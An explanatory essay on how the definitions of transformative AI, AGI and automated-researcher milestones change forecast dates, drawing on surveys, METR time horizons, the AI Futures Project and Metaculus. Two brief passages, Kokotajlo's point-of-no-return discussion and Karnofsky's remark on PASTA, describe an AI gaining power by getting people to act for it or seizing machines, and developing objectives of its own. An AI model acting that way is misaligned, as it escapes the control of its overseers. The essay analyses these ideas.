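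Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, thinks the point of no return could well come before AI transforms the economy. Automating much of the economy requires AI that is cheaper than human workers, along with new factories and robots. But a political faction could gain a great deal from one brilliant adviser, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. He also points out that by 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, long before world growth took off. This shows that power can shift before growth does, though he warns against relying heavily on the analogy. Unlike the Europeans, who had ships, soldiers and ports, an AI would have to get people to act for it or gain control of machines.

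If AI helped somebody create a virus that killed most people before the economy boomed, growth would never reach 30%, so TAI would never have arrived under a definition that requires that figure. Convergence Analysis, by contrast, includes such a virus among its examples of transformation. In a later review of his own essay, Kokotajlo stood by his view that researchers shouldn't define AI timelines in terms of economic growth.

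### Is the term too vague to forecast?

A reader of Karnofsky's later series on forecasting TAI objected that nobody could say what would count as TAI, so it made little sense to estimate the year of its arrival. The world economy almost tripled between about 1760 and 1840, but by the reader's figures it grew about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020, when computers spread around the world. The reader suggested that existing software might already have helped cause a transition comparable to the industrial revolution.

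Whether the computer age or the industrial revolution had the larger economic effect depends on the measure. Total growth was far greater in the computer age, but growth accelerated more in the industrial revolution, when it rose about tenfold and stayed higher afterwards. This is a reason to state the measure, as Cotra did. Even with a stated measure, however, it is still unclear how much of the growth is due to software.

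Karnofsky conceded that TAI was too vague to hand to professional forecasters, but thought it pointed to something important that he had not seen anyone describe better. A vague definition seems reasonable for explaining why AI deserves attention, but giving an event a 10% probability is harder to defend when two careful people could look at the same world and disagree about whether it had happened.

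In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), Karnofsky also introduced a narrower concept called PASTA, a Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement. PASTA can essentially automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. It may be one system or a collection of systems. Karnofsky hoped the term would avoid some of the "unnecessary baggage" of debates about AGI.

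PASTA gives forecasters a more definite target. Without waiting for economic statistics, they can ask whether AI can choose a research question, design an experiment, run it and interpret the result. To argue that PASTA would be transformative, Karnofsky extends the feedback loop behind the intelligence explosion to all of science and technology. Progress now depends on a limited number of human researchers, but people could make many copies of PASTA.

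The same reader pointed out that the definition of PASTA leaves open how large the speed-up would be. Computers already do calculations and simulations that once occupied many scientists, and the remaining automation could happen just as gradually. Karnofsky replied that he expected a dramatic acceleration, but this was not self-evident. The definition also leaves open whether PASTA would be dangerous. Karnofsky thinks such systems might develop objectives of their own, depending on how people train them, but an obedient PASTA would still satisfy the definition.

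### A forecast of less than 1%

In 2023 Open Philanthropy held an essay contest that asked, among other things, how likely AGI was by 2043. The organisers described AGI as AI that people could quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. The judges put the probability between about 10% and 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) put it at 0.4% in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*.

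Much of the difference comes from how strictly they read the definition. They took it to mean that AGI must be at work on a large scale by 2043, at no more than $25 an hour, including the cost of any robot body it needs. A human-level AI that wrote bestsellers and advised governments would not count if it was too expensive for ordinary work. Robots that could do most human labour would not count either if they cost more than low-paid workers.

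They then listed ten conditions and estimated the probability of each, given the others before it:

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Developers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
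| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The conditions on cost, robots and production matter most to the definition. The product of the other seven is about 9%, more than twenty times the 0.4% for all ten. The 9% is rough, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the risks of regulation and war for a world in which AGI was already becoming cheap and common. But it suggests that someone who only wanted to know when a few very expensive systems could match people should not rely on the 0.4%.

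Software progress since 2023 doesn't rescue the judges' range by itself. Even with both software conditions at 100%, the other eight give 1.7%.

Multiplying the probabilities in such calculations doesn't require the conditions to be independent, though critics often object that they aren't, because P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A) whatever the connection between A and B. But each estimate must fully reflect the success of the earlier steps. If AGI can learn faster than humans, for instance, it might help to design better chips and robots, so the chance of getting those would be higher than it looks today.

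Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this. They say they assumed much faster construction of chip factories and power plants, and higher risks of war and regulation, than they would otherwise have expected. Even so, small errors in the same direction compound over ten steps. If each condition were half as likely to fail as they estimated, the final probability would be 12%, thirty times their answer. They consider anything above 10% hard to justify, and some of the halved estimates would indeed be optimistic. But people who imagine a world where AGI already exists can easily underestimate how much else would change, and the calculation has no safeguard against making that mistake at all ten steps.

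### Rapid progress without a boom

A system could also meet every condition on ability and cost without causing the growth that Cotra's definition requires. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked economists, AI experts, the public and superforecasters, who have unusually accurate forecasting records, about several scenarios for AI in 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. Autonomous AI researchers shorten projects from years to months or days, AI outperforms all freelance programmers and paralegals, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI can perform it as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

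The scenario describes what AI can do, not how widely people use it. On average, economists gave the scenario a 14% chance. The table shows the median forecasts of annual US economic growth.

| | Overall forecast, 2045–2049 | Rapid scenario, 2025–2029 | Rapid scenario, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
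| General public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Annual growth of 3.5% instead of 2.5% would cut the time the economy takes to double from 28 years to 20. That would make the country much richer, but growth that fast has happened before, including after the Second World War. Even the median AI expert gave only a 10% chance to growth above 9.3% in the late 2040s under the rapid scenario, though some experts expected far more.

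AI of this kind would very probably meet Karnofsky's condition about the jobs of 2016. Yet the growth forecasts are far below the 20–30% in Cotra's definition, although they cover one country and hers covers the world. Whether the AI would count as TAI under her definition depends on why growth stayed low. It could still qualify if businesses were slow to adopt it, because she assumes that people use AI wherever this is profitable. It would not qualify if businesses adopted it everywhere and a few tasks that only people could do held back the rest of the economy. Karger and colleagues told participants to consider delays from regulation, social norms and the difficulty of integrating AI into businesses, so slow adoption probably explains at least part of the low forecasts.

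Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made slow adoption central to their 2025 argument that AI is a "normal technology". They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the term doesn't imply a minor technology. They distinguish inventing an AI method from building useful products with it, and both from diffusion, in which people and organisations adopt the products and change how they work. Factory owners took decades to gain much from electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades for similar reasons. If they are right, AI could still be transformative in the sense of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's middle level, which includes electricity.

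Convergence Analysis gives two reasons to expect faster change. People have been adopting new technologies more quickly, and AI agents might act on the world without waiting for anyone to adopt them. For example, an AI that could start and run its own company wouldn't have to persuade an existing company to reorganise. Its company would still need customers, permits and probably buildings, so the second reason is stronger for software than for hospitals or construction.

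Better forecasts of AI's abilities may not settle the dispute. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the economy in 2050 mainly because they had different views of how highly capable AI would affect it, rather than of how quickly AI would improve. Two economists could therefore agree on the year AI will be able to do most jobs and still predict dates for TAI, in Cotra's sense, that are decades apart.

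## Milestones defined by tasks: automated coders, automated researchers and time horizons

Forecasters can avoid some of this disagreement about the economy by choosing an earlier event inside the companies that develop AI. If AI took over AI research, it might produce systems that can do everything else, so automating this one kind of work could lead to both AGI and TAI. That is the main reason for tracking automated coders and automated researchers instead of waiting for a single, larger event. An earlier milestone also gives people more time to prevent a catastrophe.

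### From the automated coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, starts its series of milestones with the automated coder. A company developing AGI reaches this point when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Four more milestones follow:

- A superhuman AI researcher can do all AI research and development, which makes human researchers unnecessary.
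- A superintelligent AI researcher exceeds the company's best researcher by twice as much as that person exceeds the median one.
- A top-expert-dominating AI, the group's version of AGI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- An artificial superintelligence exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks.

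The meaning of "twice as much" depends on whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio. Suppose the median professional produces 1 unit of work a day and the best produces 10. The difference is 9, so a superintelligence would have to produce 18 more units than the best professional, or 28. If the gap is a ratio, the best professional is ten times as productive as the median. Doubling that gap means applying the factor of ten twice, so a superintelligence would have to be a hundred times as productive as the best professional, producing 1,000 units.

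A company can reach the automated coder milestone while still depending on its engineers, because the definition compares losing the engineers with losing the AI. Suppose a company's output is 100 with both, 30 with AI alone and 20 with engineers alone. It would rather lose the engineers, so it has reached the milestone, even though losing them would reduce its output by 70%. Similarly, a hospital might rather lay off all its radiographers than give up its scanners, even though the scanners haven't automated the radiographers' job. Doctors could operate the scanners badly, but radiographers couldn't produce scans without them.

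A reader of the group's forecasts objected that no company faces this choice. Near the threshold, the reader argued, either option would badly damage the company, and a company that could lay off its engineers painlessly would have passed the milestone long before. One of the forecasters accepted these weaknesses but said the alternatives they had considered all seemed worse. Another reader called layoffs a terrible measure because labour laws also affect them, and suggested comparing spending on AI with spending on staff.

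Spending on AI is easier to observe but is also an imperfect measure of how much work AI does. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 250 working days, that comes to $600,000, more than most software engineers earn. Yet people at OpenAI still set the research priorities. Spending can also fall when AI becomes cheaper, even if AI is doing more of the work.

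Readers also objected to "virtually all" in the definition of AGI. One called the definition useless without a number and compared forecasting AGI under it to forecasting when spaceships will travel at "almost" the speed of light, since reaching 99% is much harder than 98%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* uses a numerical definition. It requires a commercially available system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

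Numerical thresholds help, but somebody still has to list the tasks, and a system that can do 90% of them could still fail the ones on which a job depends. The vagueness of "virtually all" matters more the longer AI would take to get from 90% of tasks to 99%. Forecasters could accept the phrase if that took three months, but not if it took twenty years.

### Research interns and "powerful AI"

OpenAI defines its milestones partly by how the system works with people. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a "research intern" as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An automated AI researcher would work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment, which would allow repeated improvements. OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal and was aiming for the second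 by March 2028.

Neither definition specifies a success rate. A system that completed 20% of three-day tasks could arguably carry out such tasks, but few supervisors would accept that rate from an intern. The intern definition also allows a good deal of human help. In the six months before the September post, people intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

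OpenAI's automated researcher is also less demanding than the AI Futures Project's superhuman AI researcher, because it can have a human supervisor who chooses the problems. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain. That judgement is compatible with OpenAI's announcement about its intern.

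Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a broader milestone in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. His "powerful AI" is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, mathematics and engineering. It can use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can, and can control laboratory equipment or robots through that computer. It independently completes tasks that take hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when needed. The computers used to train it can run millions of copies, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

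This definition requires agency, since the system has to work on its own for weeks. It also requires abundance, so a system with the same abilities would not meet it if the developer could afford to run only fifty copies. But it doesn't require a fast takeoff or unipolarity, because developers could take decades to build powerful AI and several companies could each have their own.

### How METR measures a time horizon

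Tasks of "a few days" or "weeks" appear in several of these definitions. METR turned task length into a measurement in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. METR collects software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that are self-contained and have answers a computer can check.
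2. It pays skilled people to attempt most of them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people need one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. For some tasks it relies on estimates instead.
3. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
5. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

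The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, which one can write as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and k measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h, the chance is 50% whatever the value of k. Setting P to 80% gives (t/h)^k = 1/4.

Huxiu's figures for GPT-6 Astra, 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%, differ by a factor of ten. They imply that k is about 0.59. A curve with that slope would give these predictions:

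| Human time for the task | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 18 minutes | 90% |
| 70 minutes | 80% |
| 3 hours | 70% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 48 hours | 30% |

The same curve would put the 99% horizon at about 19 seconds, but that number isn't credible because hardly any tasks are short enough to test it. This is one reason METR doesn't report 99% horizons. An employer who needs reliable work would want the 80% horizon or higher, while a mathematician who can check any proof quickly might be happy with a 30% chance of success.

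A 50% horizon describes an agent's average success rate across tasks of that length, and its success rate on individual tasks can be very different. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

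The people whose completion times METR uses to measure task length start without knowing the project, much as a new employee would, so someone already familiar with it might do the same work in far less time. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as separate one-hour tasks rather than one thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel.

That last rule helps to explain a large disagreement within the AI Futures Project. In their April 2026 forecasts, Kokotajlo's median estimate of the 80% horizon needed for an automated coder was one year, while his colleague Eli Lifland's was 125 years. Forecasters could disagree about this threshold even if they agreed exactly on METR's trend. Lifland attributed most of the difference to how reliable the coder must be and how to count work that many people do at once. If 500 engineers finish a product in three months, it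 has taken 125 years of labour but only three months of calendar time.

### METR's findings in November 2026

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The horizons of the best public models had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. These models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation.

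Models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but from a lower level. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction is probably more like these tasks than like fixing a bug, which matters for forecasts that extend the coding trend to automated researchers.

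Kinniment and colleagues also warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the set that METR (2026) introduced in January took people eight hours or longer. By May, METR was warning that the set gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours. Longer tasks are expensive to add because timing three people on a 27-hour task takes 81 hours of skilled work. Tasks without checkable answers also need expert judges.

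The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation tested. But a consistent error in the human completion times, as large as the typical difference between people, could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 12 hours could be anything from about 5 to 28 hours.

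Multiplying a time horizon by the same factor may not always represent the same increase in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans. The relationship was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for models than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

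### Two percentages from two companies

Companies can also measure AI's part in their own research. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI's November post estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March. These percentages measure different things, so they don't show that OpenAI had automated nearly twice as much as Anthropic.

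| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of what? | The company's AI research and development work | Two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave to agents |
| What did the AI do? | Led the work under human supervision | Completed the task without help |

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 research tasks, each of which would take a person three hours. Its researchers give 100 to AI agents, which complete 46. The agents' success rate is 46%, but they have done less than 5% of the laboratory's work. If the researchers had given them 900 tasks and they had completed 414, their success rate would be the same, but they would have done about 41% of the work. In either case, people might have chosen every task and decided what to do with the results, so AI would have led none of the research.

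The companies also used different judges. Anthropic used ratings from its own models, while OpenAI used an AI classifier for the success rates in its September post and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This could make agents look more successful than they were if subtle failures are harder to identify than clear ones.

A success rate can also stay the same while agents improve, if researchers respond by giving them harder work. An average success rate also hides large differences between tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models.

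OpenAI's 46% would correspond to a 50% horizon of somewhat less than three hours, far below METR's 27 hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds an even larger gap at 80% success, where estimates derived from METR's data are 33 times OpenAI's in-house horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam's METR figures are extrapolated from a separate index of model ability, so the exact ratios are uncertain. But METR itself warned that its tasks are cleaner than ordinary work, and if agents struggle with vague instructions and unfamiliar code, we would expect a large gap. The gap is a good reason not to read a 27-hour horizon as the ability to do three days of a researcher's work.

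### Twice the progress or ten times the labour

Anthropic's safety policy contains another milestone, "dramatic acceleration". According to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company reaches it when AI capabilities advance at twice their fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI's contribution plausibly explains the increase. Cotra concludes from METR's investigation that Anthropic has already reached this milestone. Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" it.

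METR's central estimate was a doubling, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and the lower half of that range would miss the threshold. Outsiders can't easily check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

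Cotra argues that doubling overall progress requires a much larger increase in research labour. If better software and more computing power each contributed half of past progress, and computing power keeps growing at the same rate, software progress has to triple for the total to double. Cotra allows for software progress increasing by a factor of two to three. She then assumes that labour and experiments matter equally for software research. With a fixed supply of chips for experiments, doubling the output then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

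After allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, she estimates about ten times the labour, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally reported. The same systems can therefore be described as doubling progress or as making researchers ten times as fast, so anyone defining a milestone has to specify which measure they mean.

### The assumption behind these milestones

Choosing any milestone about automated coders or researchers assumes that automating AI research matters most, even though this assumption isn't part of the milestone's wording. A superhuman AI researcher could exist for thirty years without transforming anything else if a shortage of chips for experiments kept its discoveries few and small.

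Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that METR's findings at Anthropic strongly persuaded him that AI would fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought. They moved him only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion afterwards, because limits on computing power could still slow later progress.

Other important events might also happen before AI research is automated, and somebody who watched only for the automated coder would miss them. Call centres could replace most of their staff with AI that contributes nothing to AI research. A government could use AI to identify every dissident in a country while human engineers still wrote much of the code.

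## How the wording of the event changes the forecast date

Forecasters who agree about everything AI will do can still give different dates for "AGI" because they may be using the term for different events. To measure how much wording matters, researchers would have to ask similar people about nearly the same event in different words. Grace and colleagues came close to this in their 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers.

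### Tasks or occupations

Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. They told both groups to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". Each respondent gave three probabilities, each paired with a year. The researchers then fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

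| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents in 2023 | 1,714 | 774 |
| Year with a 10% chance | 2027 | 2037 |
| Year with a 50% chance | 2047 | 2116 |
| Year with a 50% chance, 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |

These dates are hard to reconcile. If occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI. This holds even though a surgeon has to decide which tasks to do and in what order, because deciding is itself a task. The survey's definition of FAOL also refers to an occupation as "the task".

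Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, which also exceeded sixty years in 2016 and 2022. They point out that only the HLMI question asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The FAOL question came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name an occupation that would be among the last to go. People may also not have considered physical work until they read the word "occupations", or may have been thinking about adoption despite the instructions.

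The assumption about disruption can hardly explain much of the gap. To explain all of it, disruption would have to delay the 50% year by 69 years, about as long as AI had existed as a field of research. The lead-in questions seem a more likely cause. Respondents can easily agree that machines will soon do "every task" without picturing any of the tasks, but this is harder once they have thought about how a machine would perform surgery.

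Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. Wording the question in terms of occupations rather than tasks changed the forecast date by about six times as much.

### Asking for years or for probabilities

The form of the question changed the forecast even when the event was the same. Half of the respondents estimated how likely a milestone was within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half gave the years by which they thought it 10%, 50% and 90% likely. For HLMI, the 50% point was 34 years away in the group that gave probabilities and 17 years away in the group that gave years. The survey's headline date would have been about 2057 if it had used only the first form, and about 2040 if it had used only the second. The published date of 2047 weights the two equally, and nobody knows which is more accurate.

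Changes in the forecasts over time are more trustworthy than the dates themselves. With the wording unchanged, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and the date for FAOL moved 48 years earlier. Even the 34-year answer was shorter than the 37 years given by the two forms combined in 2022. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found dates moving earlier in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, and under several definitions.

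The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* has since used HLMI in a less demanding sense, to mean AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, a definition that leaves out physical work and cost. Forecasters in an earlier round of that survey gave a median of 2030. The 2030 and 2047 forecasts differ in the event being forecast, the people asked and the year they were asked.

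### The LEAP panel and the AI Futures Project

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, regularly surveys several hundred experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked whether more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree, before 2100, that AGI existed. It used its numerical definition of AGI, which sets the bar at the 90th-percentile professional and limits the cost.

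The median expert gave this an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The experts' answers imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), although 2050 is easily misread as the year by which they think AGI is as likely as not. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, around 2057 if it rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. This calculation is approximate because the figures are medians of separate answers.

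*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) contains the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts. The forecasters all think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They put the chance of a top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%.

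| | LEAP's AGI | Top-expert-dominating AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of comparison | 90th-percentile professional | Top human experts |
| Range of work | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Cost limit | Five times human labour | None |
| Must be on sale? | Yes | No |
| Needs a panel's agreement? | Yes | No |
| Assumes no deliberate slowdown? | No | Yes |
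| Forecast | About 20% by 2039 | 35–65% before 2028 |

The 20% is the 25% conditional chance multiplied by 80%.

The difference in standards makes the gap harder to explain, because the more demanding event has the earlier date. A system that beats top experts at virtually everything will also beat a 90th-percentile professional at nearly everything, so anyone who gives such a system a 35% chance of existing before 2028 should give LEAP's performance standard at least about the same chance of being met by then.

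The other conditions make the date later. If a top-expert-dominating AI arrived at the end of 2027, cost 500 times as much as human labour, and halved in cost every year, it would meet LEAP's cost limit in just under seven years. If it then took another five years for its developer to sell it and for most panelists to agree, LEAP's event would happen around the end of 2039, still about seventeen years before the date implied by the experts' answers.

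Assuming no slowdown also raises the forecast. If Lifland and colleagues thought there was a 40% chance that a slowdown would prevent the event before 2028, dropping this assumption would lower a 50% forecast to 30%. That is still higher than the 20% LEAP's experts gave their own event by 2039.

Some of the gap comes from news that arrived between the two forecasts. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI has sped up progress there 1.7-fold. Their model's probability of this by November had been below 4%, even with the most aggressive settings any of them used. But in August, Kokotajlo already saw a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. He had moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), before LEAP began its survey.

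Most of the gap must therefore come from differences in belief. Tadepalli (2026) identifies a likely source in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. People who expect AGI late often accept that AI may automate AI research, but doubt that this would quickly produce AI that excels at everything else, since developers might need data from other fields that they can't collect quickly. METR's findings don't provide evidence about that step. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later were about equally accurate on a set of forecasts for 2025. Both groups can expect much the same from next year's models and still disagree about what will follow. Sarma and colleagues likewise found that people in the same organisations, with similar training and the same data, often reach very different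 conclusions.

Wording still causes confusion within this dispute. Tadepalli summarises the 35–65% forecast as a prediction of superintelligence in 2027, although the AI Futures Project uses that word for a later and more demanding milestone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also uses "superintelligence" for both the superhuman researcher and the top-expert-dominating AI. But he lists six events that people mean by "timelines", including the arrival of a particular ability, an effect on the physical world and the point of no return. He and the AI Futures Project are dating the same event when they forecast the superhuman researcher. He puts its chance of arriving in 2027 somewhat below 50%, so they disagree slightly.

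### Two questions on Metaculus

The forecasting platform Metaculus has separate questions on when a "weakly general" AI system and a "general" one will arrive. People often quote the date from either question as the platform's forecast for AGI.

The weakly general system must pass four tests. It must converse in writing well enough to win the silver Loebner Prize, a chatbot award, and work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to. It must also score at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admissions exam, and explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

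Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces the criteria for the general system:

- It can reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose it.
- With suitable robotic hardware, it can assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions.
- It scores at least 75% on every subject in a large test of knowledge, and 90% on average.
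- It solves at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

A single system has to do all of this. Developers can't simply join together four specialised programs.

| Median forecast | October 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | October 2027 | September 2027 |
| General AI | June 2033 | November 2030 |

In October 2026, the middle half of the forecasts for general AI ran from March 2028 to October 2036. The forecast date for weakly general AI had moved later, to June 2028, before moving earlier again. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, it had once moved from 2050 to January 2026. That month passed without the question resolving.

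The delay may reflect the choice of criteria more than the state of AI. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, said that models had met every criterion except the Atari game. This was not enough, because different models had met different criteria. A laboratory also has little commercial reason to spend 100 hours teaching its best model a game from 1984. The forecast therefore depends partly on whether anyone runs the test.

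Assembling the model car is probably the main obstacle for the general system. An AI that did all of the world's desk work but couldn't handle small parts would not count. The median Metaculus forecast for the time from weak AGI to superintelligence is 28 months. Adding that to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the date for "general" AI. Medians can't strictly be added like this, and fewer people answered that question, but the order could make sense if the superintelligence doesn't need manual skill.

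AGI also may not meet every definition of transformative AI. The median forecast, from only 35 forecasters, is that the world economy will be growing 7.4% a year five years after AGI. That would be more than double the present rate but far below the 20–30% in Cotra's definition of TAI.

Even with identical criteria, the forecast date depends on whether it is a median or an average. The Manifold market that copies Metaculus's general question has shown an expected date of 2036, years after the Metaculus median. Manifold's traders are different people from Metaculus's forecasters, but an expected date is also an average, so a small chance of a very late arrival makes it much later.

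The most likely year can be earlier than the median. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 10% in 2030 and 45% later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030. Many readers took the title of the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) for a median forecast. Kokotajlo and his colleagues later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

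### Forecasting what people will say

Somebody has to decide whether a forecast came true. The Metaculus question on general AI can resolve through a demonstration, a credible statement by the developer, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses. One person will resolve Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* by deciding whether he feels "comfortable calling it AGI" when a system meets the Metaculus criteria. Traders in this small market have put the chance that the criteria are too weak at 76%, a figure that partly reflects their predictions of his opinion.

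Unlike fixed criteria, a panel of people can recognise a system that does almost every job even if nobody has tested it on an Atari game. But forecasters then have to predict the panel's judgement as well as AI progress. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that AGI, as LEAP defines it, will exist before 2100, but thinks there is only an 8-in-9 chance that the panel would recognise it. Assuming the panel never announces AGI too early, the forecaster should answer 80%.

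LEAP itself confused the two kinds of prediction in a report on its first surveys. The surveys described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and asked experts what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which LEAP reported as the average expert's probability of that scenario. But the share of panelists expected to choose a scenario isn't the probability of that scenario. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote, for example, may be 90% sure that she will win.

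The blogger titotal explains the difference in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. To take a similar example, suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. On average, she should expect 0.23 × 80% + 0.77 × 10%, or about 26%, of the panel to choose "rapid". That is her best answer if the survey penalises squared errors, as this one did. If it penalised the size of the error without squaring it, her best answer would be 10%, which also differs from the 23% chance she gives rapid progress.

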